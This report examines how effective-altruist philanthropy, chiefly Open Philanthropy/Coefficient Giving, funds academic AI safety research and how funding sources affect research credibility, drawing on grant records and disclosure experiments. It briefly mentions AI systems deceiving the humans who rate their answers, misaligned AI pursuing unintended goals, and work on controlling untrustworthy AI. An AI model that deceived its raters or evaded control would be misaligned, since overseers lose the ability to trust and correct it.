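# Funding source as a credibility signal in academic AI safety: effective-altruist philanthropy, its critics and government grants

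## Who pays for AI safety research at universities?

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that people can no longer control. A central worry is misalignment. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* says that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and hurt people along the way. The work ranges from ordinary machine learning, such as testing how a model behaves on inputs unlike anything in its training data, to questions closer to philosophy, such as what it would mean for a machine to have learned a person's values.

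Companies, nonprofits and universities all do AI safety research. Outside the companies, a few philanthropists with ties to effective altruism have paid for much of it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and part of it gives priority to preventing human extinction. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. People who argue about its money tend not to separate whether the money changed the research, whether people believe it did, and what a careful reader should conclude from knowing who paid.

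### Why effective altruists took up AI

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, date the movement's name to 2011 and a group of Oxford academics. Its early causes were things like malaria nets and deworming, where a donor can estimate what it costs to save a life. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that effective altruism is also a social and ideological movement, one that prizes empiricism and impartiality. Effective altruists make up a small part of global health charity but dominate AI safety, partly because they arrived early, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. (Transformer is a news outlet, and Coefficient Giving is its main funder.)

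Effective-altruist donors came to fund AI safety as well as malaria nets through a method for ranking causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) ranks them by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). A catastrophe that killed everyone scores about as high on importance as anything can, even after a donor discounts it for its modest probability. A decade ago, the risk of such a catastrophe from AI was also very neglected.

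Tractability is the weakest part of the case. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the feared harms may only show up in the future, so donors get little feedback on whether their strategy works. Someone who accepts the method but thinks the probability is negligible, or that research today can't affect the outcome, would spend the money on malaria instead. Alexander Berger, now chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, writes in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that he at first doubted that the AI work was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought.

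Concern about the dangers of AI is older than the effective altruism movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, originally to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than humans at any mental task, and the institute turned to the dangers in 2005. The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of each institute's members had a background in technical AI research. They also distinguish this community from AI ethics, an academic field focused on problems such as bias, discrimination and transparency. So the study of AI risk came to computer science departments largely from outside, and it already had its own vocabulary and donors.

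### From Musk's gift to Coefficient Giving

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Forbes India reports that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who has led the couple's giving since 2011, gave the institute $1 million at about the same time. Some of the institute's money reached universities through regranting, in which an organization passes on a donor's money and chooses who receives it.

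Moskovitz and Tuna soon mattered far more to the field than Musk's one gift did. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between their foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff investigated and recommended grants, and Good Ventures paid many of them, so the same grant can appear in records under either name. AI was never the couple's main cause, and the largest share of their giving has gone to global health.

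Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority for 2016. That August, it awarded the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and co-author of a standard AI textbook (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). The proposed research included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to infer goals from the behaviour it observes.

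Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) gives academic standing as one reason for the grant. The staff hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI as a whole. They saw a 50% chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers would think its reputation in the field reasonably good. The funder was partly paying to make a subject with little standing more respectable, and it measured respectability by the opinion of its own advisers rather than that of the wider faculty.

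At the time, Russell also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, according to Open Philanthropy. The new grant was more than twice the three combined, and Open Philanthropy's staff understood that Russell would not have announced a centre of this kind without substantial new money. In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a larger five-year grant. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the amount as $11,955,246, updated in 2024.

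Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said it wanted to work with many donors, after mostly serving one couple. That explanation is consistent with its funding, since donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through the organisation in 2025. The change could also be read as a retreat from the name "effective altruism", which had suffered since the 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the effective-altruist donor Sam Bankman-Fried. The Coefficient Giving announcement doesn't contain the words "effective altruism". In an interview that TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports, Berger later said of the name that "it definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", though he defended the movement's underlying goal.

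### How much money, and how much of it reaches universities

Published totals for this funder differ by a factor of more than two for roughly the same period, mostly because they include different things. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* provides the broadest recent series.

| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
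| 2024 | Technical AI safety only | $46 million | Coefficient Giving, CEO's letter |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety only | $157 million | Coefficient Giving, CEO's letter |
| January 2024 to about the end of 2025 | "Navigating transformative AI" | More than $205 million | Transformer |
| 2024 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |
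| 2026, expected | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |

Fieldbuilding means spending on people and institutions, such as courses and fellowships that bring newcomers into the field. The two technical-only figures total $203 million, close to Transformer's $205 million, so Transformer may have counted similar spending, though the match may be a coincidence. The broader series totals $519 million for the same two years.

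TNW reports Berger's estimate that Coefficient Giving will give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. The rest is too little to cover the 2026 figure of over $1 billion for AI plus everything else the organisation funds. The AI figure probably includes the full value of multi-year commitments made that year. All of these numbers come from the funder or from outlets reporting on it, and none comes from an independent audit.

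Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million. Next are the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy at $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn finances) at $35 million, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic at $30 million. These figures are rough. Many are the compiler's best guesses, and some money may be counted twice where one funder gives through another, but the errors would have to be very large to move Coefficient Giving from first place. There is also public funding, including the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which totals £27 million with partners' contributions, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

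Coefficient Giving did not divide its September totals between universities and nonprofits, so the academic share can only be guessed. Its biggest recent grants went to nonprofits. In July 2026 Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, announced the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving had ever made. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the nonprofit's founding to June of that year. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the sum into a $108 million base, which includes a small budget for regranting, and $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder. The grant is about nine times the combined total of the two Berkeley grants, which covered ten years.

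The Coefficient Giving post also describes funding of more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The funding in the post closest to an academic grant is an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

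Another example is Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September 2026. *About Project Tailwind* presents it as a call for founders of ambitious new AI safety initiatives. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, grants range from $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for scaling one up. The same page says Coefficient Giving is best placed to fund nonprofits, though it will consider some companies. Professors could apply, but the scheme is for people who want to build an institution rather than work in an existing one, as most professors do.

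Universities may receive more of this funding than the headline grants suggest. Coefficient Giving divided its $157 million for technical work in 2025 among more than 200 grants, an average of under $800,000, which is a plausible size for a university laboratory's project. Transformer names universities among the recipients of the $205 million. The large grants do show that nonprofits can now absorb larger sums than any academic centre in this field has publicly received from Coefficient Giving. Transformer says this is partly because nonprofits can move faster than universities and have more resources for computing and pay.

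### Gifts and sponsored grants

Philanthropic money that reaches a university arrives in one of two legal forms. Details vary between institutions, and the following describes common practice in the United States.

A gift is money the donor gives permanently. The donor may restrict it to a purpose, such as a particular centre, but has no say over the work and no claim on the results. The professor or department decides how to spend the money within that purpose. The donor receives little reporting, often a yearly letter about what the money paid for. Universities charge little or no overhead on gifts. Overhead is the share an institution takes for buildings, administration and other common costs.

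A sponsored research grant is closer to a contract. The researcher submits a project description and a budget, the university signs the agreement, and the sponsor can hold the team to the plan for a fixed period. Sponsors expect progress and financial reports, and some ask for unspent money back. The researcher still runs the project and reaches the conclusions, and research universities generally refuse terms that would let a sponsor block publication. Sponsors differ most on overhead. Large research universities have commonly negotiated federal rates above 50% of most direct costs, while many private foundations cap theirs at 10% or 15%. On $1 million of direct costs, the university would receive more than $500,000 in overhead at the federal rate but only $100,000 to $150,000 from the foundation, so it may find a foundation grant less attractive than the researcher does.

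Open Philanthropy did not state in its write-up whether the 2016 Berkeley money was a gift or a sponsored grant. Knowing would help a little, because a sponsored grant gives the funder more formal control. But even a five-year gift with no written conditions can push a recipient towards certain people, questions or conclusions, because a researcher who hopes for another gift when it runs out has a reason to keep the donor happy.

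### How a funder can affect research

A funder's name on a paper is a credibility signal, an observable fact that readers use to judge how far to trust the research. The right inference depends on how the funder could have affected it.

Selection means that a funder has influence by choosing whom to fund, without changing what recipients do. Steering means that a funder influences which questions researchers take up. Altered findings are results, or reports of results, that differ from what the same researchers would have produced on the same question with a different funder.

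Open Philanthropy's own documents show that it has chosen whom to fund partly by outlook and has tried to steer research, neither of which is improper. It supported Russell partly because he seemed more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic its staff knew of. In 2025 it published a detailed request for proposals that named its priority research directions. Any such request is an attempt to steer research, whether it comes from a foundation or a government agency.

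Altered findings are much harder to detect because they don't show up on a grant page. Finding them would take something like comparing results on the same question from researchers with different funders. A funder's choice of researchers can also produce a pattern that looks like altered findings. If a funder mostly supports people who already think the danger is large, the published literature will lean that way even if every author reports honestly, and checking the papers one at a time won't reveal why.

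## Does knowing who paid change how experts judge research?

A funder's name works as a credibility signal only if readers respond to it. In experiments, physicians, economists and members of the public have all rated research lower after learning that an interested party paid for it or took part in it. None of those experiments tested how machine learning professors judge a paper funded by a philanthropist, so any conclusion about those professors has to be inferred from how other people reacted to other funders.

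### Physicians and invented drugs

*A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) presented 503 US specialists in internal medicine with abstracts of clinical trials for three made-up drugs, with names like lampytinib. According to *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, 269 physicians took part.

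Each physician read three abstracts, one each for a rigorous, a middling and a weak trial. One abstract listed a large drug company as the funder, one listed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one listed no funder. The researchers randomly matched these funding labels to the levels of rigour so they could separate the effect of the funder from the effect of the methods.

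The physicians could tell good methods from bad and were most willing to prescribe drugs tested in the most rigorous trials, but the funder also affected their ratings. Compared with naming no funder, an industry label multiplied the odds of a better rating by 0.63 for rigour, 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe. An odds ratio of 0.68 would lower a 50% chance of being willing to prescribe to about 40%. The physicians had the most confidence in trials labelled as NIH-funded.

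Physicians rated the same methods as less rigorous when a company had paid for the research. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, even large, well-designed trials lost credibility this way. That worried the researchers, who thought rigour should matter more than the funding disclosure.

Some features of the design may have enlarged the effect. The physicians knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding. Each physician also saw all the funding conditions, which invites comparison. The industry abstracts disclosed that the lead author had financial ties to the company, according to a summary from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published the study. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of a research grant from that of an author's personal income.

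Other trials found less evidence of an effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a 2019 trial with Dutch psychiatrists, the mean credibility rating was 4.64 with an industry disclosure and 4.76 without one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The psychiatrists rated abstracts with a negative result higher than those with a positive result (5.10 versus 4.29), and the funding disclosure made no difference to that gap. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial with general practitioners, also reports no evidence of a large effect. Physicians sometimes discount industry research, but a funding disclosure may have very little effect when they have no special reason to notice it.

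### Were the sceptical physicians right?

NEJM's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, argued in an editorial alongside the 2012 study that physicians should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a commentary on the journal's blog, only partly agrees, because running a trial involves far more decisions than an eight-page article can describe. A company can leave a negative study unpublished, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or promote a secondary outcome because it came out better, and the published trial may still be randomised, blinded and large. On this view, the funder's name is evidence about decisions that a reader can't see.

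That justifies some discount but doesn't settle how large it should be. The Incidental Economist points out that a list of scandals in industry research doesn't show that bias is more common there than elsewhere, and that other sponsors may have conflicts too. Pooling many studies gives better evidence. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, combined meta-analyses from medical journals and found that industry-sponsored studies were on average 1.4 times as likely as others to report a statistically significant result in the sponsor's favour. A professor who applied the medical discount to research funded by Open Philanthropy would be relying on evidence from a field where the funder often sells the product being tested.

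### Economists and ideological conflicts

Barrios and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with academic economists and a representative sample of the US public. They told respondents that every article came from a reputable peer-reviewed journal. Respondents read short descriptions of the findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned of a possible conflict of interest, which the researchers varied at random, and reported how it changed their trust. On average, a conflict reduced trust by 28%.

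| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| The author had a monetary conflict | −27% |
| The author's political ideology matched the result | −17% |
| The data were proprietary | −20% |
| The data were public | +4% |
| A company supplied the data and waived its right to review the paper | +12% |
| A company supplied the data and kept its right to review the paper | −52% |

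The ideological conflict is the closest match to effective-altruist money, because a philanthropist who worries about AI has a view about what the research will probably show rather than a drug to sell. The drop averaged 17% but varied a lot depending on whether readers shared the author's party. If machine learning faculty behave similarly, professors who already worry about advanced AI will barely react to the funder, while those who think the worry is overblown will react strongly. The match is imperfect, since respondents were judging an author's politics rather than a funder's.

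Large payments reduced trust only somewhat more than small ones. Trust fell by 37% when an author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the author had received $1 million. Barrios and colleagues think this fits motivated reasoning better than the idea that researchers sell their conclusions. The result also suggests that professors may not escape suspicion by pointing out that their philanthropic grants are small.

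Economists reduced their trust less when the author's conflict of interest was in their own field. When an expert witness in a similar case wrote an antitrust paper, economists who study industrial organisation, the field that covers competition and monopoly, lost less trust in it than financial economists did. When a financial consultant wrote about a trading strategy, the industrial organisation economists lost more. Expertise alone can't explain that reversal, so if AI safety researchers are unconcerned about their colleagues' funding, that won't be good evidence that the funding is harmless.

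These are answers to hypothetical questions, and experts may react less strongly in practice. Barrios and colleagues cite a study of a database that selects important new research for family doctors. The study found that disclosing an author's conflict of interest lowered a paper's chance of inclusion by 7% to 16.5%.

### Does a respectable partner repair the damage?

Researchers who take money from a controversial source might hope that their university's name will reassure people. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested something close to this with US adults recruited online. In one experiment, 526 people read about a planned study of the health effects of trans fats. Each person saw one of the 15 possible combinations of four partners: Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention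 (CDC, a government agency) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-governmental organisation. Another experiment, with 627 people, used a study of genetically modified grains and replaced the CDC with the Food and Drug Administration.

People used a seven-point scale to rate how fair they expected the research process to be. The table gives the average effect of including each partner on that rating.

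| Partner | Trans fats | Modified grains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kellogg's | −0.92 | −0.73 |
| Purdue University | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Government agency | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | +0.41 | +0.27 |

Neither the university nor the government agency reliably made up for the loss. In the trans fats experiment, Kellogg's alone scored 3.64. Adding Purdue raised the score to 4.23 and adding the CDC raised it to 4.17, but neither increase was statistically significant. Purdue without Kellogg's scored 5.17. The CDC did make people more willing to act on the trans fats research, but the Food and Drug Administration had no such effect in the grains experiment.

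Besley and colleagues also asked another 222 people to explain their views. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it wasn't. About 30% of those who read about a partnership with Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep the company in check.

The Union of Concerned Scientists is the closest example here to a philanthropic funder with a cause, and its presence helped. That result may not apply to effective altruism, because the researchers chose the group after people in a pre-test liked it better than similar organisations, and because it was a partner in the research and did not fund it.

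Accusations can matter as well as disclosures. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* reports experiments in which alleging a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to a scientist's claim, while alleging sloppy work or a poor education did not. A news story about who pays a researcher could therefore damage the research's credibility more than a story about its quality, at least among the general public.

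### What is known about machine learning researchers

Knowing who wrote a paper affects how computer scientists judge it, and they may respond to companies in the opposite way from physicians. At a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, the organisers showed authors' names to some reviewers and hid them from others. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) reports that reviewers who saw the names were significantly more likely to favour papers from famous authors, top universities and top companies. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) puts the effect at 1.76 times for famous authors and 1.67 times for top institutions. An employer isn't a funder, but the result is a reason to doubt that a corporate connection automatically makes a paper less credible to computer scientists.

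Machine learning has a similar pattern. The International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the field's main venues, began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) covers 5,027 submissions and reports that scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Anonymous submissions normally omit acknowledgements, so reviewers usually don't see the funder either. If funding affects a paper's standing, it probably does so later, when people decide whether to cite it, hire its author or rely on it in a policy debate.

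The most direct evidence on trust among machine learning researchers is dated. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading conferences for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of the 3,030 people they contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

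| Organisation | Mean trust, 2019 |
| --- | --- |
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
| Intergovernmental research organisations, such as CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| Government of the country where the respondent does research | 1.33 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Military of the country where the respondent does research | 0.83 |
| Facebook | 0.58 |

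Respondents trusted scientific bodies to manage AI more than they trusted companies or national governments, and they trusted some companies much more than others. But trusting an organisation to manage AI isn't the same as believing research it funds. A physicist may distrust the military and still accept a measurement that a defence agency paid for. The list of organisations included no philanthropic foundations. The answers also predate ChatGPT and the collapse of FTX, so they can't show what researchers think of OpenAI or effective altruism now.

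### A worked example of discounting

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that some risk from AI is real. A report on the risk can be alarming or reassuring. Independent researchers have an 80% chance of producing an alarming report if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't.

In 200 such cases, half with a real risk, independent researchers would raise 80 correct alarms and 20 false ones. Because 80% of the alarms are correct, an alarming report should raise the reader's belief that the risk is real from 50% to 80%. By the same reasoning, a reassuring report should lower it to 20%.

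A funder that selects people who already believe in the risk changes these odds. Suppose its researchers raise the alarm with probability 0.95 if the risk is real and 0.5 if it isn't. In the same 200 cases, they will raise 95 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm is right about 66% of the time. They will issue only 55 reassuring reports, and the risk is real in 5 of those cases, so a reassuring report should lower the reader's belief in the risk to about 9%.

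| Who wrote the report | Belief after an alarming report | Belief after a reassuring report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent researchers | 80% | 20% |
| Researchers selected for belief in the risk | 66% | 9% |
| Unknown, with an even chance of either | 71% | 16% |

A result that contradicts the funder's expectation is stronger evidence because believers rarely miss a real risk. In this example, they miss it 5% of the time, while an independent team misses it 20% of the time. When believers find no risk, the most likely explanation is that there is none.

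The selected researchers need not be dishonest for this discount to apply, and their alarms are still evidence, since 66% is well above 50%. The discount comes from their rate of false alarms. If they were instead better at finding real risks, with a 0.95 probability of raising the alarm when the danger is real and 0.2 when it isn't, their alarming report would raise belief to about 83%, more than an independent report would. Someone who wants to discount effective-altruist research therefore has to argue that the researchers would raise the alarm even if there were no danger, not only that they believed in the danger beforehand.

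When authors don't disclose their funding, as in the last row of the table, readers have to treat every report as possibly conflicted, so independent researchers lose some of the trust they would otherwise get. Barrios and colleagues make a similar correction in their estimates, because readers who expect some undisclosed conflicts have already lowered their trust before they learn of a particular one. With this correction, the 28% fall in trust implies that a conflicted paper has 39% less power to change a reader's prior belief than an identical paper without a conflict.

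Undisclosed funding is a practical problem in computing. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who have received its funding or fellowships, while a search of a large publication index found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Comparing a count of people with a count of papers can't produce a rate of non-disclosure, but a thousand funded researchers would normally write far more than 472 papers.

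Zhang and colleagues disclosed that Open Philanthropy and the Minerva Research Initiative, a US Defense Department programme, each paid for part of their survey. In it, 68% of respondents said that AI safety should have higher priority. A reader might discount that result because it suits Open Philanthropy. Respondents also reported low trust in the military, but a defence funder is unlikely to have wanted that result, so there is no similar reason to discount it.

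### When readers can check the work

The wording of Zhang and colleagues' question is a better guide to what the 68% means than the funder's name. They described AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions. Many researchers could want more of that without worrying about human extinction.

The same logic applies to data and code. If outsiders in the worked example can rerun the analysis, and doing so exposes four-fifths of the false alarms without rejecting any correct ones, the believers' 50 false alarms shrink to 10. An alarm that survives the check is then right in 95 cases out of 105, or about 90%. For independent researchers the figure rises to about 95%, so the gap between the two groups falls from 14 percentage points to 5. Readers were using the funder's name to infer facts about the work that they couldn't see,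 so the name matters less once they can see those facts.

In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, economists and the public trusted findings slightly more when the data were public. In the medical studies they pooled, the link between industry sponsorship and favourable results was far stronger in observational research, where the analyst has many choices to make, than in randomised trials. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) describes experiments in which badges for open research practices raised trust among student teachers and social scientists. It is less clear whether openness restores trust lost because of a particular funder.

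Machine learning is in some ways well placed to benefit, because a stranger with enough computing power can rerun many of its experiments. But when Zhang and colleagues asked about sharing norms in 2019, 84% of respondents said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, and only 22% said the same of the trained model. Respondents generally wanted to encourage the sharing of code and training data rather than require it.

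Checking also works better for some AI safety research than for the rest. Outsiders can rerun a test of how often a model breaks a rule, but not a forecast about systems that nobody has built. And the released code for one experiment won't show whether the researchers ran others and left them out.

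## Does effective-altruist money come with strings?

Readers who trust a paper less because Open Philanthropy funded it usually suspect that the money came with conditions, written or unwritten. Written conditions are the easiest to check, because Open Philanthropy published its calls for proposals. Readers can also see which people and topics it chose to fund, but the effect of those choices on research is hard to measure.

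### What applicants had to promise

In late 2021 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. Beckstead and Bergal, the staff members who wrote the call, offered up to $1 million for up to two years to researchers in universities, in companies or working alone. Applicants had to describe the project's steps and the outcome they hoped for, and explain how that outcome would help prevent certain failures of AI systems or make it less likely that power-seeking AI would leave humanity with little influence over the future. Staff expected this explanation to be short but planned to examine it critically.

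Recipients had to submit a three-page progress report every six months and a final report. Open Philanthropy would not renew the grants, though it might invite recipients who did outstanding work to apply for larger and longer ones.

The reporting duties are ordinary for a research grant. Many funders also ask why a project matters, but Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to answer in terms of one particular danger. A professor who wasn't worried about that danger could still argue that the project would help if it turned out to be real. Someone who thought the scenario was confused would have had trouble writing that answer honestly.

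Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for 2025 offered about $40 million, in grants typically of $50,000 to $5 million. Staff listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. They advised undecided applicants to avoid those three and ideally pick a favourite. They also admitted that the list leaned towards areas their evaluators knew, and expected to fund some work outside it.

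One area with a high bar for funding was conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI, where a philosopher might argue that people exaggerate or underestimate those risks. The experimental areas were more open. For example, staff wanted to know when AI systems trick the humans who rate their answers, and how much this matters in practice. A researcher could have taken that money and reported that the problem was minor.

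Open Philanthropy's 2025 call limited overhead to 10% of direct costs. If a university waived overhead on donations, Open Philanthropy would consider sending the money as a gift instead. It made this offer to solve an accounting problem, but a funder that wanted legal control over results would have had little reason to suggest a gift.

Neither call requires grantees to submit papers for approval or lets the funder delay publication. A signed agreement can include terms that the call leaves out, though a university would normally refuse either of these two.

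### A $165,000 summer course

Good Ventures lists a $165,000 gift to Stanford University, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It supports Philip Trammell in developing and organising an intensive summer course on the economics of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most attendees are graduate students from Stanford and other US universities. The short public description contains no conditions on readings, speakers or conclusions.

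Open Philanthropy made its gift for the course through a call for work that "builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI". According to Coefficient Giving's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk*, that call and a companion programme replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects. So Open Philanthropy supported the course as a way of bringing people into the field, rather than as economics research.

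Even without written instructions, Trammell would know that the funder considers transformative AI plausible and dangerous. But a course on this subject can also include economists who expect AI to add little to growth. Someone who suspects that the money slanted the course could check the syllabus for those economists.

### Choosing people and topics

Around 2023, Open Philanthropy told prospective grantees that it expected to find most grants "via proactive searching and networking". It funded very few unsolicited proposals, though it ran several programmes that anyone could apply to. Networking favours people whom the staff or their acquaintances already know.

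Open Philanthropy's 2021 open call for alignment projects reached researchers who had made their names in mainstream machine learning, including David Blei of Columbia, Dan Klein of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford. A funder that chose only committed believers in AI catastrophe would probably not have picked them. Open Philanthropy names 23 recipients, who shared $15.7 million, or about $680,000 each on average. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives a slightly higher total of $16.6 million and adds Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel.

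Open Philanthropy controlled the topics more tightly. When it posted a draft of the 2021 call on a forum for alignment researchers, it invited comments but warned that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions at that stage. Outside researchers had some say, since *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* credits two of them, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, as co-authors of one direction each. Of the 23 recipients, 22 had projects in one of the four directions.

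Limits on topics can exclude whole subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, covers only projects that help reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. A researcher who studies biased hiring software would need another funder.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the wider community around this money in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). They argue that AI safety has become an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classifies the study as an ethnography, based on observing places where the community meets and works. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists four of these: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and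 prize competitions.

Ahmed and colleagues use an imagined computer science student to show how the parts connect. The student joins a campus group, reads books and forum debates about AI and the future of humanity, and chooses a career to match. A few years later, the student is building language models at a company and reading the community's safety papers in the evenings. On this account, a donor who pays for the places where people form their views can affect research long before anyone applies for a grant.

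Ahmed and colleagues' main example of how funding helped the community is the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grantmaking body. In 2022 it paid for organisations, research and media that strengthened the community and spread its ideas. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt, but they found that the community remained strong. That suggests the community didn't depend on any single donor, although Open Philanthropy could still fund much of the same work.

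Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and chose not to examine parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more uniform than other young fields or that grants made it so. People who already share a belief will read the same forums and enter the same competitions whether or not a philanthropist pays. The Ahmed article also appeared in a critical special issue. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can publish, which is a complaint about companies at least as much as about foundations.

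The shared outlook also predates most of the money. Campos and Schiff trace the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to the rationalists, a subculture devoted to better reasoning that grew up around Yudkowsky's institute well before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme. They also think Open Philanthropy's $330 million in grants by 2023 let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" across the field. Open Philanthropy has roots in that culture and could have reinforced it without having created it.

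*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they expected. Seventeen people can't represent the field, but that much disagreement would be odd if funders had selected for a single opinion.

### Did funders make mechanistic interpretability popular?

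Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned by examining its internal parts. Many young AI safety researchers want to work on it, and some senior researchers blame funders for that. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, who called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, described in 2024 how the topic drew in other academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients."

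The grant records give some support to the claim that the money steers research. Interpretability was one of the four directions in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and Beckstead and Bergal were particularly interested in extending mechanistic work to larger models. Open Philanthropy lists five of the 23 recipients under interpretability. But at least two of the five, David Bau and Ruth Fong, had published on the inner workings of neural networks years earlier, so in their case Open Philanthropy selected people who were already doing the work. To show steering, one would need to find professors who changed subject.

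Effective-altruist money may have influenced academic research more through students than through grants to professors. Transformer reports that a small circle of donors aligned with effective altruism funds many of the programmes that train alignment researchers. One is MATS, which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Applications to it rose about twentyfold in three years. If its graduates look for doctoral supervisors in interpretability, a professor may take up the subject without receiving a grant from those donors.

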